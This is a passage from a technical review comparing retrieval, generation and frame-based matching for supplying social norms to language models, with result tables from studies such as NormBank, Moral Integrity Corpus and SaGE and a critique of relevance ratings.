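| Neural Norm Transformer | 36.1 |
| T5 with no earlier training on norms | 38.9 |
| Canary, first trained on Social Chemistry 101 | 39.2 |
| Canary, first trained on the Moral Integrity Corpus | 41.2 |
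| Canary, first trained on the Commonsense Norm Bank | 43.3 |

Training on Social Chemistry 101 hardly helped. The Commonsense Norm Bank, which merges that corpus with several other collections of moral judgments, helped more. The best score is well below 100, but the overlap metric understates quality because a suitable rule loses points when its wording differs from the reference.

Canary can also supply norms to another model. Kim and colleagues added its RoTs to the prompts of GPT-3 and of Instruct GPT-3, a version further trained on instructions, for 600 dialogues. Human judges preferred the replies with RoTs two to three times as often as those without, both overall and for encouraging behaviour that benefits others. With Canary's RoTs, GPT-3 matched Instruct GPT-3 overall. Canary had marked all 600 dialogues as problematic, so the test did not cover remarks that it wrongly let pass.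 Kim and colleagues also acknowledge that some of its RoTs are irrelevant to the conversation.

Because Canary is separate from the chatbot, a team can retrain Canary when norms change and leave the chatbot as it is. This partly answers the complaint that a trained model is hard to update, though editing a sentence in a bank is still much easier.

### Prompting a model with no bank

Current models can write norms without being trained on a norm corpus. *SaGE* (Bonagiri, Vennam and colleagues, 2024) used a prompt containing a definition of a rule of thumb (RoT), a few examples from the Moral Integrity Corpus, and an instruction to write a concise rule for a new question and answer.

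A developer can also use the prompt to control the form of the norm. In *Grounded Normative Rule Generation with Structured Search* (2026), a model writes norms for a simulated society of AI agents. The prompt contains a management goal and lists of the available roles, places, objects and actions. The output must fill a schema with five slots, and the norm must have a clear trigger, an obligation or prohibition, a means of enforcement and a route for appeal. These requirements make it hard for the model to give a vague norm such as "be considerate". But the schema restricts only form and vocabulary, so the model can still invent a norm that no group follows.

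A developer who has a model write the norm doesn't need to collect, store or index norms, and can describe the situation at any length. However, the developer has no list to check the model's norms against for omissions. If the prompt asks for three norms and the model supplies three, the developer can't tell from the output whether a fourth would have mattered.

### Whether anyone can check the source

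A generated norm has no record of who wrote it or for what situation. This matters most when the reader can't judge the norm directly. Someone who lives in a block of flats needs no source for "It's rude to run the blender at 5am". But a traveller who reads that guests in some country should refuse a first offer of food can't tell whether the rule is real, outdated or made up, and a record of its origin would help. People most need written norms in unfamiliar places, which is also where they find generated ones hardest to check.

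Defenders of generation can reply that stored norms often have weak sources too, as with the thousand rules in *Align on the Fly* that GPT-4 derived from NormBank. A program could also generate a norm, search a bank for support, and mark the norm as unsupported if nothing matches. But this check would flag correct norms that the bank is missing, so it would be least useful for new norms, which are the reason to generate norms.

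*Reading the Room* (2026) treats norms as patterns of behaviour that a group maintains by penalizing violations. These norms change over time, and those of a workplace team may bear no relation to anything in a model's training data, so a model writing norms from memory may miss them. When people penalize someone, they usually don't state the rule. They fall silent or stop cooperating. A general norm bank won't contain the team's norms either if no one has written them down. Once the team does, adding them to a bank takes minutes. A developer can also put them in a model's prompt, but a long list again requires a search for the ones that apply.

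Zhao and colleagues, who trained a small norm generator as a proof of concept, warn that incorrect norms may also misdirect a software agent's next actions.

### Drift towards the generic

Training on *p*(*r* | *s*), the probability of a rule given a situation, favours rules that are fairly probable in many situations over rules that fit one situation exactly. Suppose that "You should be considerate of others" has a probability of 0.02 for the blender situation and 0.01 for situations in general, while "It's rude to run the blender at 5am" has a probability of 0.01 for the blender situation and 0.00001 in general. A program that outputs the most probable rule will choose the one about being considerate. Ranking by the ratio of the two probabilities would choose the blender rule instead, because it is a thousand times more probable in this situation than in general, while the other rule is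 only twice as probable. However, the ratio also favours odd and overly specific sentences.

In *Moral Stories*, Emelin, Le Bras and colleagues (2020) found evidence of this drift. They collected 12,000 short stories, each with a norm, a situation, and one action that follows the norm and one that breaks it. In one story, a man can either walk his border collie on a leash or let her run free. They trained models to write the norm that explains the difference between the two actions. In a pilot study, the generated norms were less specific than the human ones. As a rough measure, they computed the share of word sequences up to four words long that were unique, which was 0.56 for the human norms and 0.45 to 0.46 for the generated ones.

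How a model chooses words contributes to this. Ziems and colleagues got their most relevant RoTs from beam search, and those RoTs averaged 8.2 words for GPT-2 and 8.9 for T5, compared with 9.8 for a random sample of human-written ones. Raters scored some generated RoTs as more fluent than the human ones. Ziems and colleagues suspect that the generated RoTs' more neutral style appealed to a broader range of raters, in which case human ratings can reward this fault.

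These results come from models of 2019 and 2020. Present-day models will add conditions to a norm if prompted to, but the problem persists. The rubric that Zhang and colleagues use to score generated norms in 2026 checks for norms that are too generic and for unsupported details, which a model may add to make a norm sound specific.

### Rules that change when the question is reworded

If a model writes a new norm for every query, two people who describe the same situation in different words may get different norms. Bonagiri and colleagues measured a closely related effect with a score called Semantic Graph Entropy (SaGE). They took 10,000 moral questions from the Moral Integrity Corpus and had the language model Vicuna-13b write five paraphrases of each, keeping only those that passed an automatic quality check. Eleven models answered all the paraphrases. Vicuna then inferred a rule of thumb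 from each question and answer, which gave up to five per original question for each model.

An encoder turns the RoTs into vectors, and sim(*i*, *j*) is the cosine similarity of RoTs *i* and *j*. For *n* RoTs, leaving out the similarity of each RoT with itself, the calculation is

*p*ᵢ = Σⱼ sim(*i*, *j*) / Σᵢ Σⱼ sim(*i*, *j*)

*H* = −Σᵢ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ

λ = Σᵢ Σⱼ sim(*i*, *j*) / (*n*(*n* − 1))

Here *p*ᵢ is the share of the total similarity that involves RoT *i*, *H* is the entropy of those shares, and λ is the average similarity. As printed, the paper's formula for the final score gives values above 1, but all the reported scores are below 1. The reported scores fit λ · *H* / ln *n*, which the example below uses.

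Suppose three paraphrases lead to three RoTs, and every pair has a similarity of 0.9. The shares are equal, so *H* = ln 3 and the score is 0.9. If two RoTs have a similarity of 0.9 but the third has a similarity of only 0.2 with each of them, λ falls to 0.43, *H* / ln 3 to 0.92, and the score to 0.40. The score mostly reflects average similarity, with a small extra penalty for an outlier.

GPT-3.5 Turbo had the highest score for answers, 0.681, and its RoTs scored 0.478. GPT-4's RoTs scored 0.438, and the highest score for RoTs was 0.575, from a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. Having a model pick its words less randomly made its repeated answers to an identical question more consistent but made almost no difference across paraphrases, so the variation came mainly from the wording of the question. Bonagiri and colleagues also had people judge whether pairs of answers to 500 questions meant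 the same thing. SaGE scores on the RoTs had a correlation of 0.59 with those judgments, compared with 0.53 for the best existing measure.

This evidence against norm generation is weaker than it may appear. The eleven models answered questions rather than listing norms, so some of the variation may come from how Vicuna inferred norms from their answers. All the models date from 2023 or earlier. Search can also be unstable, because rewording a situation changes its vector and can change the top five norms. Bonagiri and colleagues didn't run a search on their paraphrases, so their results can't show which approach is more stable.

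In a test of one remedy, GPT-3.5 answered 500 hand-picked questions with a human-written rule of thumb from the Moral Integrity Corpus in the prompt and an instruction to keep it in mind. Its score rose from 0.438 to 0.548. (In the main results, which use a different sample, GPT-3.5 scored 0.478 without a rule.) Some of the gain may be automatic, because a model that follows a given rule will produce answers from which Vicuna infers the same rule. Still, the result favours a stored norm over one the model works out afresh each time. To get the same gain in practice, a search would have to find the same rule for every wording of the question.

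## Matching norms on setting, roles and constraints

A frame is a set of labelled facts about a situation, such as where it takes place, each person's role and what else is going on. To match on frames, a program would work out these facts first and then look for norms whose conditions agree with them. Text search and norm generation start from the wording of the situation instead. People who favour frames consider wording a poor guide, because the same act can be acceptable under one norm and wrong under another.

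Ziems and colleagues, who built NormBank, give dancing as an example. Most people accept it in casual settings and expect it of a professional dancer. In a hospital waiting room, most people would let a young child dance but would not expect it of an adult visiting a dying relative. A text search for norms about dancing in hospitals provides little basis for ranking either the child's norm or the adult's above the other.

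Leaving out the conditions can also make harmless acts look bad. Delphi, a model trained to judge short descriptions of actions, rated breathing heavily and yelling with clenched fists as inappropriate. NormBank includes contexts in which both are fine, such as an athlete breathing heavily on a track or someone yelling on a roller coaster.

In the paper's best example, it is usually okay for a waiter to drink soda and usually okay to drink soda while working, but not okay for a waiter to drink soda while working. If a text search returns only the two permissive norms, a program that combines them will conclude that a working waiter may drink soda. Those norms hold for the typical cases people picture, perhaps a waiter on a break or an office worker at a desk, but a waiter on shift fits neither case. The program therefore needs a norm for the combination. Logicians call reasoning non-monotonic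 when an extra fact can cancel a conclusion that held without it.

### How NormBank describes a situation

NormBank uses SCENE (Situational Constraints for social Expectations, Norms, and Etiquette), a taxonomy of conditions. The taxonomy follows the sociologist Erving Goffman, who in 1959 compared social life to theatre, with people playing roles in a setting before an audience.

| Part of the frame | Size | Examples |
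|---|---|---|
| Setting | 129 | restaurant, bus, elevator |
| Environment | 404 constraints | time of day, noise, weather, country, holidays |
| Role | 928 | customer, barista, dentist |
| Attribute | 578 constraints | age bracket, religion, diet, being dizzy |
| Behaviour | about 113 per setting | drinking coffee, reading a book |

A behaviour can be the act that a norm judges or a condition on another act, as working is for the waiter.

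Ziems and colleagues took the settings from a knowledge base of everyday concepts and a collection of labelled film scenes. They drew the attributes and most of the environmental conditions from earlier research, and added restrictions, such as formality, after feedback from workers. To list roles and both typical and unexpected behaviours, they prompted GPT-3 with phrases such as "Some roles at a casino:".

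Workers on Social Chemistry 101 started from a situation and wrote norms for it. NormBank workers instead started from a setting and a behaviour, such as spitting at a dentist's office, and described contexts in which the behaviour would be expected, okay or unexpected. Spitting there is unexpected from the dentist or from a patient who is checking in.

Of the three labels, "expected" covers what duty requires and what people anticipate with high probability. "Okay" covers what people permit or anticipate with moderate probability, and "unexpected" covers taboos and things hardly anyone does. In the workers' entry test, the correct answers were that carrying a gun can be expected on an airplane (presumably for an air marshal) and that reading a book is not expected of a passenger, because reading is only okay.

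Retrieval is less useful when a norm's label mixes approval with frequency. For example, wearing a dinner jacket on a morning bus and spitting on the driver could both be labeled "unexpected". A program that retrieves only that label can't determine whether to warn the person.

Each constraint is a record with four parts: a category, a name, a relation and a value. For example, the category could be environment, the name temperature, the relation "is" and the value "freezing". Workers joined constraints with AND and OR, and a norm applies to a frame *F* if every constraint in at least one of its groups holds:

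applies(*F*) = OR over groups *i* of [ AND over constraints *j* in group *i* of *c*ᵢⱼ(*F*) ]

Another question in the entry test shows that this logic is easy to get wrong. A worker wants to record that eating shrimp in a restaurant is unexpected for Jews, Hindus, vegans and vegetarians, and joins the four conditions with AND. The worker should have used OR, because AND limits the norm to someone who is all four at once. For the opposite norm, that eating shrimp is okay, the worker has to negate each condition and join them with AND.

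The finished bank has 155,423 norms and 408,407 constraints, or 2.63 constraints per norm. It covers 70,215 distinct situations, which Ziems and colleagues define as combinations of constraints. About 94% of the constraints fit the taxonomy, but workers chose the value from a prepared list only 69% of the time. They typed their own value for 59% of the constraints on what else the person is doing, 33% of those on attributes, 27% of those on the environment and 9% of those on roles. A program can match identical values such as "waiter" exactly, but it needs some measure of similarity to match differently worded ones such as "carrying plates" and "serving food".

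To qualify, workers had to answer at least five of six test questions correctly and submit three good trial tasks, with 75 to 200 words of personal feedback on each trial. They earned a median of $30 an hour, including an 18-cent bonus for each additional constraint. The bonus encouraged detailed contexts, but it may also have led workers to add conditions that the norm doesn't need, which would make a filter reject the norm in situations where it holds.

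### How far people agree with the entries

Ziems and colleagues first tested whether a model can learn from the conditions. They used 80% of the bank for training and 10% each for development and testing, with no pair of setting and behaviour in more than one part. This meant a model couldn't score well by remembering that drinking coffee in a café is usually fine. Each model received the setting, the behaviour and the constraints, and chose one of the three labels. RoBERTa, an encoder from 2019, did best, with an accuracy of 75.4% and an F1 (which combines precision and recall) of 72.1. BERT's F1 was 71.3 and ALBERT's was 67.1.

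This shows that small models can apply conditions to new pairs fairly well. But all three models received the constraints, so their scores don't show how much the constraints helped. Also, a worker wrote the constraints, whereas a retrieval system has to extract them from a sentence.

In the second experiment, models received the setting, the behaviour and a label, and had to write constraints that make the label true. Ziems and colleagues trained BART, GPT-2 and T5 for this and gave GPT-3 seven examples in the prompt. Human raters judged whether all the constraints could be true together ("sensible") and whether they led to the label ("correct"). The table shows the best trained model, both versions of GPT-3 and the entries workers wrote for the bank.

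| Who wrote the constraints | Constraints per norm | Sensible | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 1.62 | 100% | 46% |
| GPT-3 davinci-002 | 5.31 | 87.3% | 49% |
| GPT-3 davinci-003 | 2.34 | 95% | 61.1% |
| NormBank workers | 2.68 | 82.5% | 55% |

With about 300 examples per row, the six-point gap between davinci-003 and the workers could be chance. The models still made odd mistakes. GPT-3 once answered that drinking milk on an athletic field is unexpected in warm weather if the person is not the coach and is not there to hydrate. BART gave a better condition, that the person is an athlete who is playing.

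Even if a system always finds the NormBank entry whose conditions match the situation exactly, most raters will reject about 45 of every 100 entries it returns. Retrieving more entries and taking a vote helps little. If each entry independently has a 55% chance of being correct, the chance that at least three out of five are correct is 59%. Raters also judged that about one in six human-written entries contains conditions that can't all be true together, so no real situation could match it.

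Some of the rejected entries may be right. One worker, who probably knew the Cambodian tradition of Pithi Srang Preah, marked honouring one's ancestors as normal for Cambodians at their New Year, while someone unfamiliar with the custom marked it as unexpected. Ziems and colleagues attribute such disagreements to differences in age, profession and worldview. A system can't determine from the entry whether the worker was mistaken or the rater didn't know the custom.

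Ziems and colleagues also used NormBank as training data. They took their best label classifier and trained it further on four other tests of social and moral judgment. Training on NormBank first raised accuracy from 64.3% to 71.1% on choosing between two actions in a moral dilemma, from 59.9% to 64.2% on questions about people's motives and reactions, from 59.8% to 61.2% on questions about cause and effect, and from 68.3% to 68.7% on judging anecdotes. The models retrieved nothing in these tests, so the gains are only weak evidence of how well NormBank works as a store to search.

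### Banks that language models wrote

Paying workers to write conditions is slow and expensive, so later projects had language models write the norms. In *NORMSAGE*, Fung, Charkaborty and colleagues (2022) prompted GPT-3 to extract norms from English and Chinese conversations, such as television scenes, text messages and phone calls, and then to check whether each norm was correct and relevant to the conversation. Human raters gave the norms 3.9 out of 5 for relevance. A structured prompt, which added a template for the form of a norm or cues about culture and topic, raised the score to 4.5. Norms retrieved by search from Social Chemistry 101 scored 3.8, and raters placed them among the best for a conversation 6.2% of the time, compared with 70.4% for norms from the structured prompt.

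In *Multi-Cultural Norm Base*, Pham, Qu and colleagues (2024) gave ChatGPT a frame of ten facts instead of a conversation. The facts included the culture, topic, location, formality, and the age, gender and relative power of the two speakers. ChatGPT wrote norms on the pattern "In [X] culture, it is good to do action [Y], under situation [Z]", and they used a second prompt to remove norms judged wrong for the culture. This produced 155,929 norms from 28,804 frames, for American, British, Canadian, Indian, Afghan and Chinese culture.

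Before writing any norms, Pham and colleagues removed frames that seemed unrealistic, such as a student and a professor discussing trivialities in a police station. They trained a classifier, kept only frames with a predicted probability of at least 0.995 of being valid, and added 30 handwritten rules. NormBank had deliberately sought untypical situations, because that is where norms change. Frames should help most in those situations, and a bank that leaves them out will be weakest there.

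Raters from each culture scored a sample of the norms. Correctness averaged 3.83 out of 5, ranging from 3.16 for British norms to 4.05 for Canadian ones. The number of raters is unclear because the paper mentions five raters for each norm in one place and one annotator per culture in another. Pham and colleagues also found that ChatGPT didn't use all the facts in a frame, which often made the norms too general.

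That generality makes this bank hard to search by frame. NormBank's constraints are conditions under which a norm holds, whereas a frame in the Multi-Cultural Norm Base records the input ChatGPT was given when it wrote the norm. A norm about greeting one's elders may therefore be stored under a restaurant frame even though it applies everywhere. Pham and colleagues also deleted near-duplicates across frames within each culture, so a norm that ChatGPT wrote for two frames may be stored under only one. A search that requires a matching frame would miss it in the other.

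Qu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Frame-based Construction of Sociocultural NormBases for Socially-Aware Dialogues*, built a Chinese bank of 140,669 norms. They gave GPT-3.5 6,433 dialogues from *SocialDial* (2023), each with a frame of six labels: the kind of norm, formality, location, social distance, social relation and topic. When a dialogue had no frame, GPT-3.5 predicted one. Human raters scored the relevance of norms from labelled frames at 3.98 and from predicted frames at 3.94, and the two sets of norms overlapped almost completely (F1 of 0.95). Either the predicted frames were good, or the frames had little influence on the norms. Qu and colleagues suggest that the dialogue mattered more than the frame.

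They also ran a retrieval experiment. For each new dialogue, the system encoded the text with BERT, found the five most similar dialogues in *SocialDial* and collected the norms recorded for them. GPT-4 then predicted the six facts in the new dialogue's frame with no norms, with one norm chosen at random from those retrieved, or with all of them. The scores are F1 values from 0 to 1.

| Fact to predict | No norms | One norm | All retrieved norms |
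|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of norm | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Formality | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| Location | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| Social distance | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Social relation | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Topic | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.68 |

The norms helped with most facts, although the search ignored the frames and matched only on text. This tests whether norms help to identify a frame, not whether a frame helps to find norms. Some of the gain may also come from the test dialogues and the stored ones both being from *SocialDial*. The stored norms reflect their dialogues' frames, so a norm that mentions students and professors could reveal the relation in a similar dialogue.

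Pham and colleagues tested retrieval on NormBank by having Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters choose one of three labels for a behaviour and its constraints. Its F1 was 9.7 without help, 20.4 with norms from the Multi-Cultural Norm Base, 24.2 with norms from NormBank and 45.3 after training on NormBank. The first score is so low that the model may have misunderstood the task, in which case part of the gain would come from seeing an example. On EtiCor, a collection of etiquette statements from five world regions, norms from NormBank lowered the score from 72.5 to 68.9, while norms from the Multi-Cultural Norm Base raised it to 75.3. Pham and colleagues tried retrieving one to ten norms, and retrieving one worked best in both tests.

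Pujari and Goldwasser (2024), in *LLM-Human Pipeline for Cultural Grounding of Conversations*, grouped norms before attaching conditions to them. GPT-3.5 described the norms at work in about 23,000 Chinese conversations, and annotators who knew the culture sorted the descriptions into "norm concepts" with the help of automatic clustering. Each concept briefly describes a violation and specifies the settings where the norm applies, who must follow it and who is affected. For example, "Respect for Authority" applies in workplaces, families and organizations. Subordinates must follow it, and the people affected are those with power over them.

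Separating the two groups prevents mistakes that a search by topic can make, such as applying a student's duties towards a professor to the professor. But 35 concepts covered only 64% of the descriptions, so a system that used only those concepts would have no entry for the rest.

### Using a frame to find the norm

Qu and colleagues searched by text, and Pham and colleagues say only that their search returns the most relevant norms. A search that uses the frame itself would have four steps. Suppose someone writes "I'm waiting tables and I'd like a soda", and the bank holds these norms about drinking soda in a restaurant.

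| Norm | Label | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| A | okay | the person is a waiter |
| B | okay | the person is working |
| C | unexpected | the person is a waiter AND is working |
| D | okay | the person is a customer |
| E | unexpected | the person is a waiter AND the house rules forbid drinks on the floor |

A language model parses the situation by filling in a form with the categories of SCENE. The setting is a restaurant, the behaviour is drinking soda, the role is waiter and the current activity is working. The model should mark everything else, including the house rules, as unknown rather than guess.

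The program keeps the norms for this setting and behaviour. NormBank has on average about 1,200 norms and 113 behaviours per setting, or about eleven norms for each pair. The program then marks each condition as true, false or unknown. A group joined by AND is false if any condition in it is false, true if all are true, and unknown otherwise. Here A, B and C are true, D is false and E is unknown.

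The program then ranks the remaining norms. A and B permit the soda and C does not. C should take precedence because it includes all the conditions of A and B and adds others, so it describes this situation more closely. In symbols, if cond(*m*) ⊂ cond(*n*) and both norms hold, *n* takes precedence. Simply counting conditions would rank a norm with four trivial conditions above one with two important ones. If neither norm's conditions include the other's, there is no logical reason to prefer either, so the program should return both.

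When a fact is unknown, the program should check whether that fact could change the label. Suppose the message had been "I'm a waiter and I'd like a soda", which doesn't give the current activity. Norm A would match, but whether B and C match would be unknown. A program that discards every norm with an unknown condition would return A and permit the soda, which is wrong if the waiter is on shift. Because A and C have different labels, the program should ask whether the person is working, or give both answers with their conditions. If all the remaining norms had the same label, it would not need to ask. When no norm matches, the program can drop the condition it is least sure of and search again, but it should then report a weaker match.

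Facts will often be missing, because people rarely mention what they take for granted. Under one NormBank entry, it is okay to smoke a cigar in a limousine if the smoker is an adult, the companion is older than a grade-school child and doesn't mind smoke, and the limousine's rules allow it. A one-line message about a cigar is unlikely to show whether all four conditions hold.

### Strict filters and softer matching

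A simpler method is to add the facts to the text of the query and search by similarity. This works with any bank, even one without labelled conditions, and a wrong fact lowers the right norm's score instead of ruling the norm out. But a condition then becomes just a few more words to compare. Norm C shares "waiter" and "working" with the query, while norm A shares "waiter" and everything about the soda, so an encoder may not give the extra condition enough weight to rank C first. Encoders also have trouble with "not" and "and", which NormBank's conditions rely on.

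A strict filter excludes any norm with a false condition, however similar its topic, and an editor can see which condition excluded it. But one parsing error is enough to exclude the right norm. If a program gets each fact right 90% of the time, and errors are independent, it will get all the facts right for a norm with three conditions 73% of the time. At 80% per fact, that falls to 51%. The scores in the "no norms" column of Qu and colleagues' experiment suggest that GPT-4 was less than 80% accurate on some facts, although those scores exaggerate the difficulty because they count rare values as much as common ones. Current models should do better.

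To combine the two methods, a program can filter strictly on facts that are easy to establish (such as the setting or the country), match the behaviour by text similarity, and then have a language model read the remaining norms and their conditions. This is practical for NormBank because few norms remain for each pair of setting and behaviour.

*Cultural Compass* (Cheng, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar combination to check whether chatbots follow norms. Its taxonomy labels each norm by culture, by whether it is general or tied to one kind of situation, and by whether it governs dealings between people, between a person and an AI system, or both. A norm about tipping the waiter can only govern dealings between people, while a norm against bringing up someone's personal wealth uninvited could govern both. A program can use these labels to shorten the list of norms, and a language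 model then picks the ones relevant to the prompt.

Cheng and colleagues wrote half of their test prompts without naming the country, so a filter by country has to rely on a guess or on what the system knows about the user. Cheng and colleagues present their results as a demonstration and say that human experts still need to check the language model's judgments.

The training data for Zhang and colleagues' norm generator also depends on conditions. For each of 340 norms, a language model wrote three scenarios with the same conditions, in which the person has not yet acted, follows the norm, or breaks it. NormBank instead keeps the behaviour the same and varies the conditions. A model needs to learn from both kinds of contrast. NormBank can teach it that a norm stops applying when the role changes, and Zhang and colleagues' data can teach it that a norm still applies after somebody has broken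 it. Small models got this second point wrong in Singh and colleagues' tests of applicability.

### Situations that do not fit a frame

Ziems and colleagues acknowledge that some situations can't reasonably be expressed as a set of constraints, because the logic may be too hard for a person to formulate or the list too long for a model to read. Situations that depend on the history between people are probably an example. Whether you may skip a friend's wedding can depend on whether she came to yours, why she didn't, and whether you have made up since. A worker could enter all this as custom constraints, but hardly any other situation would match them. A sentence such as "it's understandable to turn down an invitation from someone who let you down" covers the case less exactly but is much easier to reuse.

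Defenders of frames can reply that a system could use them for the many everyday cases that roles, places and times decide, and use a text search for the rest. But the system then needs a way to tell the two kinds of case apart. A frame for the wedding would look complete, with a setting, two roles and a behaviour, and nothing in it would indicate that the history was missing.

The annotators' background also limits NormBank. All of them spoke English and lived in the United States in 2022. The bank's country field has 195 values, so a program can search for norms that hold in Cambodia, but the results are mostly what Americans believed about Cambodia. The matching country label may make these norms look better founded than they are. The banks that ChatGPT wrote have a similar problem, since the model learned about each culture from its training text.

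Ziems and colleagues have no data on how quickly NormBank's entries go out of date. They describe the norms as observations of what people expect and do not want anyone to use them as personal guidance. Users must sign an agreement that says so, which rules out some obvious applications, such as an assistant that searches NormBank to advise travellers on how to behave.

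## How relevance is judged and how often norms are off target

Searching, generating and matching on frames can all supply norms that don't apply to the situation. To measure how often this happens, researchers usually ask people, or more recently a language model, to rate how relevant a norm is to a situation. The ratings depend on whether the rater takes "relevant" to mean that the norm is about the same topic as the situation, that its conditions hold in the situation, or that it affects the verdict.

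Suppose a student eats a sandwich in a library's reading room, and a system supplies four norms for judging whether that is all right.

| Norm | Same topic? | Conditions hold? | Affects the verdict? |
|---|---|---|---|
| It's okay to eat in a library café. | yes | no | no |
| You should keep your voice down in a reading room. | yes | yes | no |
| You shouldn't eat in a reading room. | yes | yes | yes |
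| It's inconsiderate to distract people who are concentrating. | no | yes | yes |

A rater who looks for a shared topic rejects only the norm about distraction, which mentions neither libraries nor food. A rater who checks whether each norm's conditions are met rejects only the café norm. Both report a precision of 75%, although they disagree about two of the four norms. A rater who looks for norms that help answer the question accepts only the ban on eating and the norm about distraction, for a precision of 50%.

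A norm is off target when it doesn't apply, so only the café norm is off target here. The norm about voices applies because the student is in a reading room, but it doesn't help with the sandwich.

### Ratings from 1 to 3 for Social Chemistry 101

In 2020, Forbes and colleagues had people rate the relevance of rules of thumb (RoTs) from 1 to 3 for situations that their models had not seen in training. They describe relevance as whether an RoT actually applies to the situation, which seems to mean that its conditions hold. But they don't report the wording of the question, what a score of 2 stood for, how many people rated each RoT or how often the raters agreed.

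Raters may well have accepted RoTs that were merely on topic, because the corpus itself only required its writers to make sure that an RoT was inspired by the situation. For a person who wants to withdraw a friend's wedding invitation, the instructions list "It's devastating to be excluded from a wedding you were invited to" as acceptable. This RoT describes how the friend will feel but doesn't address whether the person may withdraw the invitation.

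In one setting, each model chose its own labels, such as the moral foundation, and wrote an RoT to match. In the other, the controlled setting, it had to follow labels that people had chosen for the situation.

| Source of the RoT | Model picks the labels | Controlled |
|---|---|---|
| Random RoT | 1.25 | 1.20 |
| GPT-2 XL, trained only on the corpus | 1.37 | 1.35 |
| Retrieval with BERTScore | 2.00 | 2.00 |
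| GPT-2 Small | 2.03 | 2.10 |
| GPT | 2.23 | 2.21 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2.53 | 2.65 |
| BART | 2.60 | 2.60 |
| T5 | 2.78 | 2.77 |

The labels made little difference to relevance. The retriever, which took an RoT from the most similar training situation, scored 2.00 with or without the labels. It did about as well as the smallest generator and worse than the larger ones.

These averages don't give the share of off-target RoTs, but they do limit it. If a share *x* of the ratings were 1, the average *m* would be highest when all the other ratings were 3. So *m* ≤ *x* + 3(1 − *x*), which gives

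*x* ≤ (3 − *m*) / 2

T5's average rating was 2.78, so at most 11% of its ratings were 1. The upper limit is about 24% for GPT-2 XL and 50% for the retriever. The retriever's average of 2.00 could mean that it is exactly right half the time and useless the other half, or that it always returns something loosely related. A designer would want to know which, because a filter could remove useless RoTs but would have little to remove if all were loosely related.

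By the same kind of arithmetic, between 12.5% and 25% of the ratings for random RoTs were above 1. Some of these ratings are probably rater error, but the corpus also contains RoTs that fit many quarrels, such as "You should respect other people's property", so a randomly drawn RoT will sometimes look relevant.

### Ratings from 1 to 5 for chatbot replies

For the Moral Integrity Corpus, Ziems and colleagues published the relevance question they gave raters. Raters had to assume that the rule of thumb was true and then judge how well it applied to the chatbot's answer to the specific question it was asked. Three workers rated each item from 1 to 5, and there were 200 items for each model and 200 for a set of human-written rules of thumb.

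Assuming that the RoT is true separates whether a norm applies from whether the rater agrees with it. In one exchange in the corpus about smoking marijuana illegally, the chatbot answers that it smokes to relax. A rater who sees nothing wrong with that can still give "It is bad to use harmful substances" a 5 for relevance.

But this question does not measure whether a norm affects the verdict. The chatbot's answer breaks that RoT and another against breaking the law, but it agrees with two others, that it's okay to try recreational drugs and that people should be able to use any treatment that works. All four could earn a 5, so a program that received only the two permissive ones would have highly relevant norms but none that the answer breaks.

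The next table gives results for each model and each way of choosing words. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable next word, and nucleus sampling draws at random from the most probable ones. For beam search and nucleus sampling, the researchers produced three candidates and kept the one with the highest score. The last column is ROUGE-L, which measures how much the wording overlaps with human-written RoTs.

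| Source of the RoT | Relevance (1–5) | Fluency (1–5) | Overlap (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random RoT | 2.37 | 4.45 | 26.2 |
| Retrieval with Sentence-BERT | 3.65 | 4.57 | 33.1 |
| GPT-2, greedy | 3.64 | 4.44 | 33.2 |
| GPT-2, nucleus | 3.66 | 4.50 | 36.7 |
| GPT-2, beam | 4.03 | 4.57 | 51.6 |
| T5, greedy | 3.57 | 4.29 | 36.1 |
| T5, nucleus | 3.71 | 4.33 | 39.6 |
| T5, beam | 4.02 | 4.51 | 52.6 |
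| BART, greedy | 2.35 | 4.62 | 39.9 |
| BART, nucleus | 2.30 | 4.67 | 40.6 |
| BART, beam | 2.44 | 4.60 | 39.4 |
| Human | 4.03 | 4.55 | – |

In the comparison by Ziems and colleagues, retrieval with the encoder Sentence-BERT scored lower than GPT-2 and T5 with beam search, but higher than the greedy versions of both models, far higher than BART, and almost the same as GPT-2 with nucleus sampling. Their conclusion that retrieval is inferior to the generators is therefore too broad. The retrieval method found the most similar exchange in the training data and picked one of its RoTs at random, without comparing the RoT with the new exchange. A reranker would probably have narrowed the gap with the beam-search models.

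The best generators matched the human RoTs on relevance and beat them only on fluency and form, meaning whether an RoT has a single judgment and a single action. Ziems and colleagues suspect that raters prefer a neutral style, which may explain the fluency scores. BART wrote the most fluent RoTs, but they were no more relevant than random ones.

BART's results also show that automatic scores can mislead. Its RoTs overlapped more with the human ones than the retrieved RoTs did (ROUGE-L of 39.9 against 33.1 for the greedy version), but human raters scored retrieval 1.3 points higher.

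Ziems and colleagues also report that even their best T5 model wrote irrelevant RoTs, with a relevance below 2, nearly 28% of the time. This is the closest thing in these studies to an off-target rate, but it is hard to reconcile with the model's average relevance of 4.02 on a five-point scale. With that average, at most 24.5% of the ratings can be 1. If the 28% refers to the average of three workers' ratings, an RoT could score up to 1.67 and still count, but nearly all the others would need a 5 from all three workers. The figure may come from a run with a lower average, or it may count every RoT that any one worker rated 1.

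There is also no figure for the share of human RoTs rated below 2. These RoTs averaged 4.03, so they must have received some low ratings too. If a similar share fell below 2, the 28% would reflect strict or inconsistent raters as much as a weak model.

Ziems and colleagues also had a GPT-2 trained on Social Chemistry 101 write RoTs for the chatbot exchanges. Its relevance was 3.68, about the same as the 3.66 for a GPT-2 trained on the exchanges themselves and sampled in a similar way. However, its RoTs averaged 33 words instead of about ten, and raters considered only 64% of them well formed. A longer text has more chances to mention something relevant, so relevance ratings alone can favour rambling.

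Scores from the two corpora are not comparable. A random RoT scored an eighth of the way up the scale in Social Chemistry 101 and a third of the way up in the Moral Integrity Corpus. The raters, the wording and the variety of topics all differed, and any of these could explain the gap.

### NORMCRAFT's trained generator

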